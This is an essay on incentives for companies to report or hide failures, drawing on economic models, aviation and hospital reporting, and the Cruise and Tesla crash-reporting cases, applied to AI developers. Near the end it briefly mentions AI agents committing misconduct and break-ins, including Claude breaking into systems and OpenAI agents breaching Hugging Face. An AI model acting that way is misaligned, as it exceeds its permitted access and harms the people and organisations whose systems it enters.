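If reporting a failure costs $10 million and the chance of discovery is 20 percent, the extra penalty for hiding it has to exceed $40 million before reporting pays. If the chance is 80 percent, the extra penalty only has to exceed $2.5 million.

| Chance of discovery | Extra penalty needed if the failure costs $10 million | Extra penalty needed if it costs $20 million |
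|---|---|---|
| 1% | $990 million | $1,980 million |
| 20% | $40 million | $80 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $20 million |
| 80% | $2.5 million | $5 million |

Doubling the cost of a failure doubles the extra penalty needed to make reporting it pay. So if customers, juries and regulators become stricter about a failure while the penalty for concealment stays the same, some companies that would have reported it will start hiding it. If the extra penalty is $20 million, reporting a $10 million failure pays when the chance of discovery is above one in three, but for a $20 million failure the chance must be above one in two.

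Finding more errors therefore raises p, which encourages companies to report failures, while judging errors strictly and punishing them heavily raises C, which encourages companies to hide them. Strict judgment probably does little to discourage companies from reporting crashes on public streets, because those are hard to hide. But if an AI agent misbehaves in a private test, where the chance of discovery might be 1 percent, few fines would be large enough to make a purely self-interested company report it.

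Heavier punishment still gives a company that hides failures some reason to prevent them, but less than it appears to. If a company would pay $10 million for a failure it reports, and an extra $20 million if it is caught hiding one, then a 20 percent chance of discovery makes hiding the failure cost $6 million on average. If heavier punishment doubles the cost of a reported failure to $20 million, the average cost of hiding it rises by only $2 million, to $8 million.

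Actual penalties for not reporting a failure can be small by these standards. The maximum fine for failing to report a driverless-car crash is $27,874 a day, which would take about 90 days to reach $2.5 million and nearly four years to reach $40 million. But a company can also lose its permit, as Cruise did in California in 2023.

A failure is also easier to hide when fewer people inside the company know about it. If five engineers know, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of telling an outsider, the failure has about a 5 percent chance of getting out. If 100 employees know, with the same 1 percent chance each, it has about a 63 percent chance.

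The model leaves out conscience. Many people report failures because they think they should, or because they don't want anyone else to get hurt. The model also treats a company as one person, but the engineer who found the failure may fear blame from a manager far more than the company fears a fine.

### Choosing whether to look

A company can't report or hide a failure that it hasn't found, and it may prefer not to find one. Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and has a 30 percent chance of revealing a fault, which the company would then have to report at a cost of $10 million. The expected cost of testing is $4 million. If the company skips the test, and outsiders have a 20 percent chance of discovering any fault, at the same $10 million cost to the company, its expected cost is only $0.6 million. It would owe no penalty for concealment, because it wouldn't have known about the fault.

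Skipping the test saves $3.4 million no matter how large the penalty for concealment is. Raising that penalty could make things worse if a company that used to find faults and quietly fix them decides to stop looking for them.

Companies have other reasons to test. In this example, testing pays if fixing a fault early saves the company more than about $11 million, perhaps because the fault would otherwise ruin a product launch. This incentive is weakest for faults that mainly hurt other people. It is also weak for searches of old records, which can reveal misconduct that the company can no longer prevent. Anthropic searched its transcripts, but a developer that had never done so would have had nothing to disclose.

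### A lower price for confessing

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the standard argument for leniency toward people who confess. In its model, an authority examines people at random, with probability p, and imposes a penalty, s, on anyone it finds to have done harm. Someone who confesses pays a smaller amount, r, and avoids the examination. People confess if r is no more than p × s. With a 20 percent chance of examination and a $50 million penalty, they confess if r is $10 million or less.

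The $40 million discount for confessing doesn't weaken deterrence, because anyone deciding whether to do harm expects to pay $10 million on average whether or not they later confess. The authority saves the cost of examining everyone who confesses, and people who dislike risk can pay a known amount instead of risking a much larger one. Kaplow and Shavell prove that any scheme without confessions can be replaced by one that uses them, produces the same behavior and costs less to enforce.

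The right discount for confessing depends on how likely the authority is to catch the person anyway. If the chance is 20 percent, the discount should be 80 percent of the penalty, and if the chance is 80 percent, it should be 20 percent. Someone who confesses before investigators have any evidence should therefore get a much larger discount than someone who confesses when about to be caught.

In the basic model, people know what they did and how likely they are to be caught, and they care only about the average cost. The authority never makes a mistake and can collect penalties for free. Kaplow and Shavell relax several of these assumptions. If examinations sometimes miss the guilty or accuse the innocent, the authority has to examine more people to deter as much harm, so each confession saves it more work. But if every report costs money to process, confessions to minor violations may not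 be worth collecting, which is part of their explanation for why drivers don't report their own illegal left turns.

They also consider why people often stay silent in practice. They think the discount is often too small. Some people underestimate the risk of getting caught, while others correctly judge that they will probably get away with it. A company may also not realize it has done anything reportable, for instance because it doesn't know a chemical it uses is regulated.

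Concern for reputation makes it harder to get companies to report their failures. Suppose a failure costs a company $10 million, of which $6 million is lost business and $4 million is a fine. If the regulator waives the fine for companies that report, the extra penalty needed to deter hiding, at a 20 percent chance of discovery, falls from $40 million to $20 million. The regulator can't waive the lost business. It could keep the company's name secret, but that would leave customers uninformed.

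### When silence looks like bad news

Companies might also disclose failures without any threat of punishment. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that if buyers assume a silent company has something to hide, every company except the worst has a reason to disclose.

Suppose five AI developers have had 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 serious failures. If none publishes its number, buyers assume the average, 20, for each. The developers with 0 and 10 therefore gain by publishing. Buyers then assume 30 for each of the remaining three, so the developer with 20 publishes too. That raises the average for the last two to 35, so the developer with 30 also publishes. The developer with 40 gains nothing by publishing, but buyers can infer its number because it is the only one that hasn't published.

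This works only if buyers know that every developer has a failure count, can check it, and notice when one is missing. Publishing the count must also do little harm itself. Each condition is doubtful for AI failures. A developer that never searched its records has no count to publish, so a developer hiding 40 failures can pass for one that didn't look. Buyers also can't easily compare lists that depend on how thoroughly each developer searched. And a detailed disclosure could help the developer's competitors or people suing it.

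Companies may volunteer little about AI failures. *Whose Risks Count?* matched 1,901 AI incidents with the US securities filings of the companies that made or used the systems. In half of the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In another 5 percent, it disclosed the type of risk only afterwards. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

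Much of this silence was probably legal. Companies have to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and many harms to other people never cost investors money. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem. Investors who don't care about a harm have no reason to treat a company's silence about it as bad news.

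A company can also avoid appearing silent about its risks by warning about everything. The share of S&P 500 companies that name AI as a material risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025, so the warning no longer distinguishes one company from another. *Whose Risks Count?* describes a similar problem with cybersecurity. Companies that warned of cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer breaches later, but the link weakened after regulators issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to give such warnings regardless of their exposure. The paper also cites evidence that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have already accounted for the risk, but a vague warning could still reduce a failure's effect on the share price without revealing that any failure had occurred.

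### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

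The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded in 1975 with a program for reporting such near misses. It received no reports, according to General Aviation News (2012), because the agency could take away pilots' licenses. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, says only that the program ran for about a year "without result," but adds that people in aviation also distrusted the FAA because they believed it had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near collisions that they had helped with. The airline pilots' union insisted that someone other than the FAA receive the reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

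NASA took over as a go-between in April 1976. It removes the reporter's identity from each report, and the FAA agrees not to fine or suspend people for violations they report if they meet certain conditions. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the current ones. The violation must be inadvertent and can't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years, and the person must file the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it. The words "should have known" make it harder to benefit from not looking for violations.

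In the model, a pilot loses almost nothing by reporting, but one who stays silent risks a penalty if the FAA finds out some other way. Reporting is therefore the better choice even when discovery is unlikely. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now usually gets more than 10,000, for a total of over 2.3 million. NASA has used the reports to send more than 8,150 alerts to organizations that could fix a hazard. Eisenbraun mentions a 1979 alert that led a major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slick in wet weather.

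The reports can't show how often pilots make mistakes, because nobody knows what share of errors people report. The number of reports also depends on traffic. It fell 39 percent in 2020, presumably because far fewer planes were flying. But an airport can still use a report to fix a slippery runway without knowing the error rate.

It's also hard to tell which part of the arrangement persuaded pilots, because NASA's involvement and the backing of the pilots' organizations arrived together. Air traffic controllers provide clearer evidence. They could already report to NASA with protection from FAA discipline, but they sent at most 1,689 reports in any year from 2001 to 2011. The FAA and the controllers agreed on a separate non-punitive program with local committees to review the reports, and it produced 8,474 reports in 2010, five times that peak (Rosenkrans, 2012, *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded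 Version)*). Controllers surely weren't making five times as many errors, so legal protection alone had not been enough to get most of them to report.

In 1979 the FAA's administrator proposed ending what he called "blanket immunity," because the agency believed this leniency kept it from enforcing its rules properly. Aviation groups objected, and he settled for a compromise. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems try both to learn from failures and to hold people accountable for them. The prospect of a fine discourages the voluntary reports that learning depends on.

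Aviation's reporting system may not transfer easily to AI companies. Pilots have no customers to lose, and they benefit directly from one another's reports because they could face the same hazards. NASA also agreed at the start to remove the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft from its database. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so outsiders could often guess which one had written an anonymous report.

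### Better hospital teams with more recorded errors

In a study published in 1996, the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson found that well-led hospital teams had more medication errors on record, though she had expected them to make fewer. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes how she reached that result.

Edmondson studied eight units in two hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by checking patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors, including potential harms, per thousand patient days. Meanwhile, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about how their units worked. Units whose members thought more highly of the nurse manager's coaching had higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched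 perfectly.

One explanation is that better teams were more willing to talk about errors. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error rates or survey results, observed the eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, with one clear exception. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in an authoritarian unit who told the researchers, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

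The best evidence comes from how investigators learned of the errors. The number of errors known only because someone volunteered them rose strongly with the quality of coaching, with a correlation of 0.79. For errors that also showed up in the charts, the correlation was 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with eight units. If better-led teams had simply made more mistakes, the charts should have shown a similar pattern.

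Eight units is a very small sample, and Psych Safety stresses that Edmondson couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so she didn't establish that open teams were safer. But recorded errors varied tenfold between units, and an administrator who treated them as a measure of safety could badly misjudge the units. Punishing the unit with the most recorded errors could teach its nurses to stop reporting them.

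The penalty for reporting an error here came mostly from a nurse's own manager, even though the nurses worked under the same hospital rules and laws. A regulator could promise an AI company complete leniency and still receive no reports if engineers expect their managers to treat them like the nurse in the authoritarian unit.

### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

Surgeons can hardly hide a patient's death, but they can decline to operate on patients who are likely to die. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery, including figures for individual surgeons. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so surgeons who took difficult cases wouldn't look worse.

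Many surgeons apparently didn't trust the adjustment. In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors that Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein published in 1996, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the reports had made them less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59 percent said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. The doctors may have disliked the reports and had a reason to exaggerate the damage.

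In a 2003 paper, David Dranove and colleagues used records from Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, to compare changes among elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in the rest of the country. After the reports began, surgery in the two states shifted toward healthier patients. Sicker patients were more likely to reach hospitals suited to them, but they still had worse outcomes overall, and treatment cost more.

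Other evidence is more favorable. Eric Peterson and colleagues reported in 1998 that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery had fallen 33 percent among New York's Medicare patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 percent nationally. They found no sign that elderly patients had lost access to surgery. But they followed people who had the operation, and you'd also expect that group's death rate to fall if surgeons were choosing healthier patients.

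People may therefore respond to a higher chance of discovery by turning down difficult cases rather than improving their work, especially if they think their record won't reflect how difficult their cases were. A robotaxi company could likewise lower its crash rate by avoiding difficult streets. That would be sensible if people drive those streets more safely than its cars do, but it would lead to more crashes if the cars are safer.

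### Mines whose records reached investors

Mining is the clearest case of safety improving after publicity. After an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, the US Congress required companies with publicly traded securities to disclose their mines' safety violations in their financial reports. The Mine Safety and Health Administration had published the same violations on its website since 2000, so the law revealed almost nothing new, but it put the information where investors would see it.

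Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners had to include this information in their financial reports with mines whose owners didn't. They used records from 2002 to 2013 and measured how much each group changed, which controls for lasting differences between mines and for nationwide trends. Citations for safety violations fell about 11 percent at the affected mines relative to the others, and injuries fell about 13 percent. The affected mines averaged 1.45 injuries for every 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people, so the drop is about one fewer injury a year for every 500 miners.

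Hiding could have produced the same numbers, so the researchers tried to rule it out. They counted only injuries that killed someone, disabled them permanently or kept them off work for at least a week, because workers and mine operators are less likely to conceal those. The financial reports also focused on violations and deaths, so leaving out a broken leg wouldn't have improved them. Minor citations, which didn't have to appear in the reports, fell too. They would have risen if inspectors had gone easier on public companies by downgrading serious violations to minor ones.

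Public outrage over the explosion probably doesn't explain the later difference on its own, though it might have affected large public companies more than private ones. Christensen and colleagues checked this against an earlier law, passed after a mining disaster in 2006, which applied to every mine. The two groups responded to that law similarly. They had also followed similar trends before 2010.

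As safety improved, coal output per hour of work fell about 7 percent at the affected mines, which the researchers estimate cost around 0.9 percent of revenue. Owners also became somewhat more likely to close their most dangerous mines. This resembles the surgeons turning away very sick patients, but those patients may go without treatment, whereas closing a dangerous mine protects the people who would have worked in it.

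Owners seem to have acted partly because of investors. When inspectors find an imminent danger, most of the affected companies must announce it in a separate filing within four business days. Before the law, share prices barely moved when the regulator posted such a finding online. Afterwards, they fell by an average of 0.7 percent over five trading days. The evidence for this drop is weaker than the evidence on injuries, because relatively few companies made such filings.

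In the hide-or-report model, greater publicity raises C, which should have encouraged mine owners to hide violations. But they had little opportunity to do so, because government inspectors recorded the violations and had to visit every underground mine at least four times a year. An AI company mostly keeps its own record of how its agents behave in testing, so similar publicity could lead it to fix its agents, record less of what they do, or stop looking for failures.

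## What have developers done under close scrutiny?

Developers have responded very differently. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), left the worst part of a crash out of its first reports to the federal regulator. Tesla reported crashes to the regulator but kept its accounts of what happened from the public. Waymo, which reports under the same federal order, also publishes enough data for outsiders to check its crash rate. Fear of bad press clearly affected what Cruise told reporters, but it's much less clear that scrutiny caused the gaps in its federal reports or Tesla's secrecy.

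### Twenty feet in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a Nissan driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light, then drove away. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. According to Cruise, the software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. It dragged her about 20 feet, and she suffered serious injuries.

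California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The company then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Its report, which Cruise (2024) made public, reconstructs the day after the crash in detail.

| Time on October 3 | What Cruise's staff knew or did |
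|---|---|
| 12:53 a.m. | Published a statement that left out the dragging, which its authors didn't yet know about |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer told a chat channel with 77 members that the car seemed to have moved with the woman underneath |
| 6:00 and 6:45 a.m. | More than 100 employees, and then the senior leaders, discussed the dragging |
| 10:30 a.m. | Briefed NHTSA without mentioning it |
| 11:30 a.m. | Briefed the California DMV without mentioning it |
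| 1:40 p.m. | Sent NHTSA the full video, which shows the dragging |
| 2:37 p.m. | Filed a crash report with NHTSA that left it out |
| 3:30 p.m. | Showed the full video to city police, fire and transit officials, who discussed the dragging with them |

The first news stories blamed Cruise's car for the crash and didn't mention the Nissan. That was unfair, since the police concluded that the Nissan's driver was most at fault. Cruise counted 165 pieces of press coverage and more than 2,500 mentions on social media, more than for any of its earlier incidents. That night, one executive wrote to another that the company was "under siege" and "drowning."

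Cruise's leaders set out to prove that the Nissan had hit the woman first. They had a 14-second video that showed this, and their communications staff played reporters a slowed-down version that ended before the dragging. They also told reporters that the Cruise car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian," which they believed when they drafted the statement.

By 7 a.m. Cruise's senior leaders knew that a sentence in their published statement was false, and they discussed whether to correct it. One person told Quinn Emanuel that the leaders feared losing credibility if they edited the statement. The head of communications didn't want to start another news cycle. An employee summed up the leaders' position as not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner." Staff kept giving reporters the false sentence well into the afternoon, and several outlets repeated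 it. On October 5, a Forbes reporter asked whether the car had dragged the woman, and Cruise decided not to answer him. His article the next day appears to be the first public report that it had.

### A frozen video and a missing paragraph

Cruise's staff did intend to show regulators the full 45-second video and wait for questions because, as several of them put it, "the video speaks for itself." Notes from a meeting before the NHTSA briefing show that they expected to have to explain why the car had moved again, which a deputy general counsel called the "biggest issue candidly."

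The engineer who played the video for NHTSA was using his home internet connection, and the picture kept freezing or going blank. He paused the video to take questions and never restarted it. None of the six Cruise employees at the briefing told the regulators about the part they had missed. One of the company's lawyers wrote afterwards that the briefing had gone "as well as it could," but that the video had cut out before the car started moving again.

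The DMV briefing an hour later went much the same way. The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended remember playing the full video, and a forensic search of the engineer's computer couldn't settle the question. Two people gave investigators secondhand accounts that a colleague had been relieved the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, and Cruise didn't send the department the full video for ten days.

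The written report is harder to excuse because no internet connection was involved. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires details from before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the report and sent it to two lawyers who had attended that morning's NHTSA briefing. Someone changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian," but nobody suggested adding that the car had dragged her.

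A week later the same paralegal had to file an update. He asked colleagues for news of the incident and the woman's condition. One replied that he had no news, but he meant only about her condition. The paralegal told NHTSA that there were no updates, and no lawyer checked. Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report on November 3, after pressure from GM and ten days after losing its California permits.

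### No intent to deceive, and then an admission

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's employees had tried to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials, among other things. Its best argument was that people trying to hide the dragging wouldn't have sent NHTSA a video of it the same afternoon, or shown the video to the police.

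Cruise and GM paid for the investigation, the firm didn't interview any regulators, and some workers who had been at the scene declined to talk or never replied.

In November 2024, ten months after that report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal crime. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes the charge as providing a false record with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation. Prosecutors can still pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the terms of its agreement with them within three years.

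The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The criminal charge concerned the written report, while the law firm's argument about good faith rests mainly on the video that staff tried to show in the briefings. A company may also admit to a charge to avoid a trial, and the prosecutors' announcement doesn't identify anyone who decided to leave the dragging out. The admission establishes that Cruise was legally responsible for a false report, but not that its leaders planned to keep the dragging secret from NHTSA.

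Such a plan would have made little sense. In the hide-or-report model, hiding a failure benefits the developer when outsiders are unlikely to discover it, but by then more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. One engineer had pointed out that anyone could infer it by comparing the video of the first impact with social media footage of where the car ended up. NHTSA had already had the full video for nearly an hour when Cruise filed the report that left out part of what the video showed.

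A better explanation is that Cruise's leaders were so busy defending the company over the first impact that nobody took charge of explaining the second. If so, a larger fine for concealment might not have helped much, because the people filling in the form weren't weighing the consequences of getting caught. By contrast, the leaders discussed whether to leave the press with a false statement and chose to do so.

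Cruise's silence also kept regulators out of a safety decision. On October 3, its engineering and safety teams asked whether the company should take its cars off the road until they could better detect a person underneath. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case." He may have been right that it was rare, but the DMV, which could have ordered the cars off the road that day, didn't know there was a decision to make. In November, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars.

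### What it cost Cruise

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million. NHTSA required it to pay $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and the criminal fine was $500,000. California's utilities regulator, which licenses taxi services, added $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise had withheld complete information, according to NBC Bay Area. That was the most it could impose. Claims Journal's *GM Self-Driving Unit Cruise Admits to Submitting False Report, Will Pay Fine* (2024) reports that GM settled with the injured woman for $8 million or more, nearly four times the total fines.

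Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. The company stopped driving everywhere in the US, canceled its expansion plans and laid off 24 percent of its employees. Vogt resigned and the company dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*.

Some of these consequences came from the crash itself rather than from Cruise's concealment. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists several grounds for suspending the permits, including that the company had misrepresented safety information and that its cars weren't safe for the public. The DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging in its first phone call. An executive at another company couldn't tell from this case how much Cruise would have avoided by being honest.

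NHTSA discovered the omission by requesting and watching the video. It then required Cruise to report its mileage, traffic violations and software updates, and to meet with the agency every quarter. Cruise also amended its reports on four other crashes to add detail, so the omission wasn't entirely due to the chaos of that night.

### Seventeen blacked-out crashes

Tesla withheld crash details openly and apparently lawfully. The federal order lets companies ask NHTSA to keep confidential business information out of the public version of their crash reports. When Tesla began testing robotaxis in Austin, Texas, in 2025, it used this option to black out the written account of every crash, so that only the agency could read them.

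In May 2026 Tesla filed new versions of all 17 reports with the accounts restored. *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, from the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, reproduces them. The reports cover crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, and each car had a safety monitor on board.

| What happened, by Tesla's account | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 |
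| The automated system hit a stationary object | 5 |
| A remote operator drove the Tesla into something | 2 |
| A dog ran into the Tesla | 1 |
| A tire went flat and hit a curb | 1 |

Most of the crashes were minor and not the software's fault. In seven of the eight collisions with other road users, the Tesla was stopped or barely moving. The software's errors included backing into a utility pole at 1 mile per hour and clipping a parked tow truck.

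The two crashes with remote operators are more troubling. In both, the car had got stuck or needed directions, and an employee elsewhere took over and drove it into a fixed object, a metal fence in one case and a construction barricade in the other. Outsiders who knew only that a robotaxi had hit such an object would have blamed the software. By July 2026 Tesla had reported 22 crashes, including a third with a remote operator, in Houston. According to Electrek (2026), the Houston report was the first in which Tesla used the form's own field to identify the driver as remote.

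Electrek contrasts Tesla with Waymo, Zoox and other operators, which filed detailed accounts. The contrast is real but somewhat overstated, since IIHS found that nearly all the accounts filed through 2024 were at least partly redacted.

Tesla's secrecy may have damaged its reputation. Critics could imagine that the blacked-out passages hid serious failures, when about half of them described someone else's bad driving. This fits the economists' theory that people take silence as bad news, but not their prediction that a company with a decent record will therefore speak up, since Tesla waited most of a year to publish accounts that were largely favorable to it.

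### The case for confidentiality

The Washington Post sued NHTSA for fuller records of crashes involving driver assistance, and Tesla asked the judge to block their release. Tesla argued that it "would suffer financial and economic harm," according to Electrek, because competitors could use the data to assess its progress. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* explains that rivals could compare how well different versions of the software work and perhaps count the crashes linked to each one.

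The argument has some force for software versions. If a competitor learned that crashes had fallen sharply after a particular update, it would know that Tesla had solved something and roughly when. But a customer or a safety researcher would want to know the same thing, and the update might equally have made the cars worse. The argument is much weaker for the written accounts, because it's hard to see what Zoox would learn from reading that a truck hit a Tesla at a stop sign.

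Other carmakers don't seem to need the same protection. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* found that GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none of their accounts of crashes involving driver assistance, while Tesla blacks out 99.9 percent. Tesla does have more at stake, since it files about 85 percent of the industry's reports, on nearly 4,000 crashes so far. Its larger share doesn't prove that its system is worse, because Tesla's customers probably drive many more miles with driver assistance on, and cars that transmit data after a crash give a company more crashes to report.

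### Fatal crashes that looked like human error

Tesla restored the accounts of its robotaxi crashes, but those of crashes involving its Level 2 systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, are still blacked out. Electrek's reporters have therefore tried to match the federal reports of these crashes to local news stories. The public reports still give the city, the month, the model, the type of road and a time. The reporters convert the time to the local zone, compare it with the time police gave, and check that no other crash that month fits.

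By mid-October 2026 they had matched nine fatal crashes. The police or the press had described each as an ordinary accident, without mentioning driver assistance. In Missouri a driver had "veered off" an interstate, and in New Jersey a driver "lost control" and crossed the median. In Ohio, local outlets called the vehicle that killed a motorcyclist "a sedan," so readers didn't know it was a Tesla. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches in November.

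Two of the nine crashes, one in Florida and one in Arizona, are similar. In each, a Tesla was stopped in a freeway lane when another vehicle hit it from behind and killed the driver. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, points out that Tesla blacked out the reasons the cars had stopped. Without those reasons, readers can't tell whether the software braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a dangerous defect, or stopped because the driver had fallen ill, which might be a safety feature working badly in traffic.

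The matches don't show that driver assistance caused any of these deaths. A company has to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so the driver's own actions in that time may have caused the crash. In one of the Texas cases, the car was going 104 miles per hour and police suspected a medical emergency. Electrek has also campaigned against the redactions, and its reporters can match only the crashes that left enough information to identify them.

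But the matches do show how a crash involving a machine can enter the public record as a purely human one. Police can hold the driver responsible without asking about the software. Unlike the invented hospital, whose own records blamed its nurses, Tesla told NHTSA about the software. That lets the regulator look for a pattern, which families, journalists and other drivers can't do.

### Reports that arrived months late

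Information is less useful to a regulator if it arrives late. Companies must report the more serious crashes within one or five days of learning about them. In September 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla reports that had arrived several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists more than 120 of these reports.

The agency had preliminary information that faulty communication modules in some cars might have kept crash data from reaching Tesla, and it asked for a history of system outages. But it also asked when the first Tesla employee learned of each crash, and whether customers had reported crashes that the company never passed on. It didn't accuse Tesla of delaying on purpose. The inquiry was still open in October 2026.

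A late crash report can do harm that an annual count doesn't show. Suppose an update makes a car brake for shadows, and the first ten crashes happen in March. NHTSA could ask questions before April if it learned of them within a week. If it didn't learn of them until September, the year's total would be the same, but drivers would have spent six more months with the fault.

Reporting violations carry daily fines, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. For a company of Tesla's size, the cap may matter more than the daily rate, because it limits the total no matter how many reports are late.

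Tesla publishes safety statistics that favor its cars. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticized these figures in a June 2026 letter that drew on a Reuters investigation (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Tesla had counted only its own crashes in which an airbag opened, then compared them with national data on crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, many of which are milder. The reverse mistake makes Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers.

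Tesla also counts a crash against Full Self-Driving only if the system was on in the five seconds before impact. If the car heads for a barrier and the driver takes over ten seconds before hitting it, the crash belongs in the federal file but not in Tesla's statistics. Outsiders could check how often this happens if they could read the accounts.

### What companies tell their investors

Cruise and Tesla are two companies in one industry. *Whose Risks Count?* covers 328 companies, but unlike the Cruise and Tesla cases, it compares AI incidents with securities filings. The study used language models to sort both the incidents and the companies' warnings, drawn from 18,229 filings, into 24 types of risk.

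*Whose Risks Count?* shows that companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk for half of the incidents overall, but that coverage has improved quickly, except for "social system harms" such as disinformation.

| Type of incident | Share never disclosed, earlier | Share never disclosed, recently |
|---|---|---|
| All matched incidents | 68% (2022) | 26% (first half of 2026) |
| System failures | 61% (2016 to 2019) | 19% (2024 to 2026) |
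| Discrimination and toxic content that demean groups | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

This is probably a smaller move toward openness than it appears. The researchers counted a risk as disclosed if a filing mentioned its general type, and almost half of the valid matches rest on a broad sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies also rarely showed publicly that they had learned from a particular failure. When an incident followed a warning about that risk, they left the passage unchanged 45 percent of the time and made only unspecific changes another 44 percent.

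The gap between system failures and social harms is more informative. Companies had warned in advance of 62 percent of the system failures but only 1 percent of the social harms. The more risks a company warns about, the more incidents its warnings will match by chance, so the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents and counted again. Chance alone would have produced figures of 54 percent for system failures and 29 percent for social harms. Companies seem to warn about failures that could cost them money and leave out harms to everyone else.

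None of this shows that companies concealed the incidents. Every incident in the study came from public databases, so somebody, usually a journalist, had already revealed it. For example, independent news sites in Turkey lost most of their traffic after Google changed its search algorithm in 2024. Its parent company's filings didn't mention that type of harm, but the harm was publicly known. A failure that a company had hidden would be missing from the databases and therefore from the study.

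Tesla had warned investors in advance about the type of risk involved in 93 percent of its incidents, the highest share among the eight companies with the most disclosed incidents. Meta's share was 41 percent. Yet Tesla also redacts nearly all of its accounts of crashes involving driver assistance. A company can warn investors that driver assistance may lead to accidents and still tell the public almost nothing about any particular accident, so the measure has little to do with concealment.

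The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose hidden failures matter most for advanced AI, because they didn't file annual reports with the securities regulator. Yet OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Google's parent, Alphabet.

### Companies that published more

Close scrutiny does not always drive companies into secrecy. Waymo faces the same reporting order as Tesla, and regulators have investigated it repeatedly, yet it publishes its mileage and the files behind its safety claims.

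Waymo also has the most to gain from openness, because its low crash rate is good advertising. It shows that a company under close scrutiny can be open when the news is good. A better test of its openness would be what it publishes if its injury rate rises for a year.

AI laboratories have published worse news about themselves, including OpenAI's 19 cases of misconduct by its agents and Anthropic's four break-ins by Claude. These are counterexamples, because few outsiders could have discovered most of the cases. But the laboratories published them in the same year that Hugging Face announced a break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. A laboratory that expects outsiders to announce more such incidents has a reason to publish its own account first.

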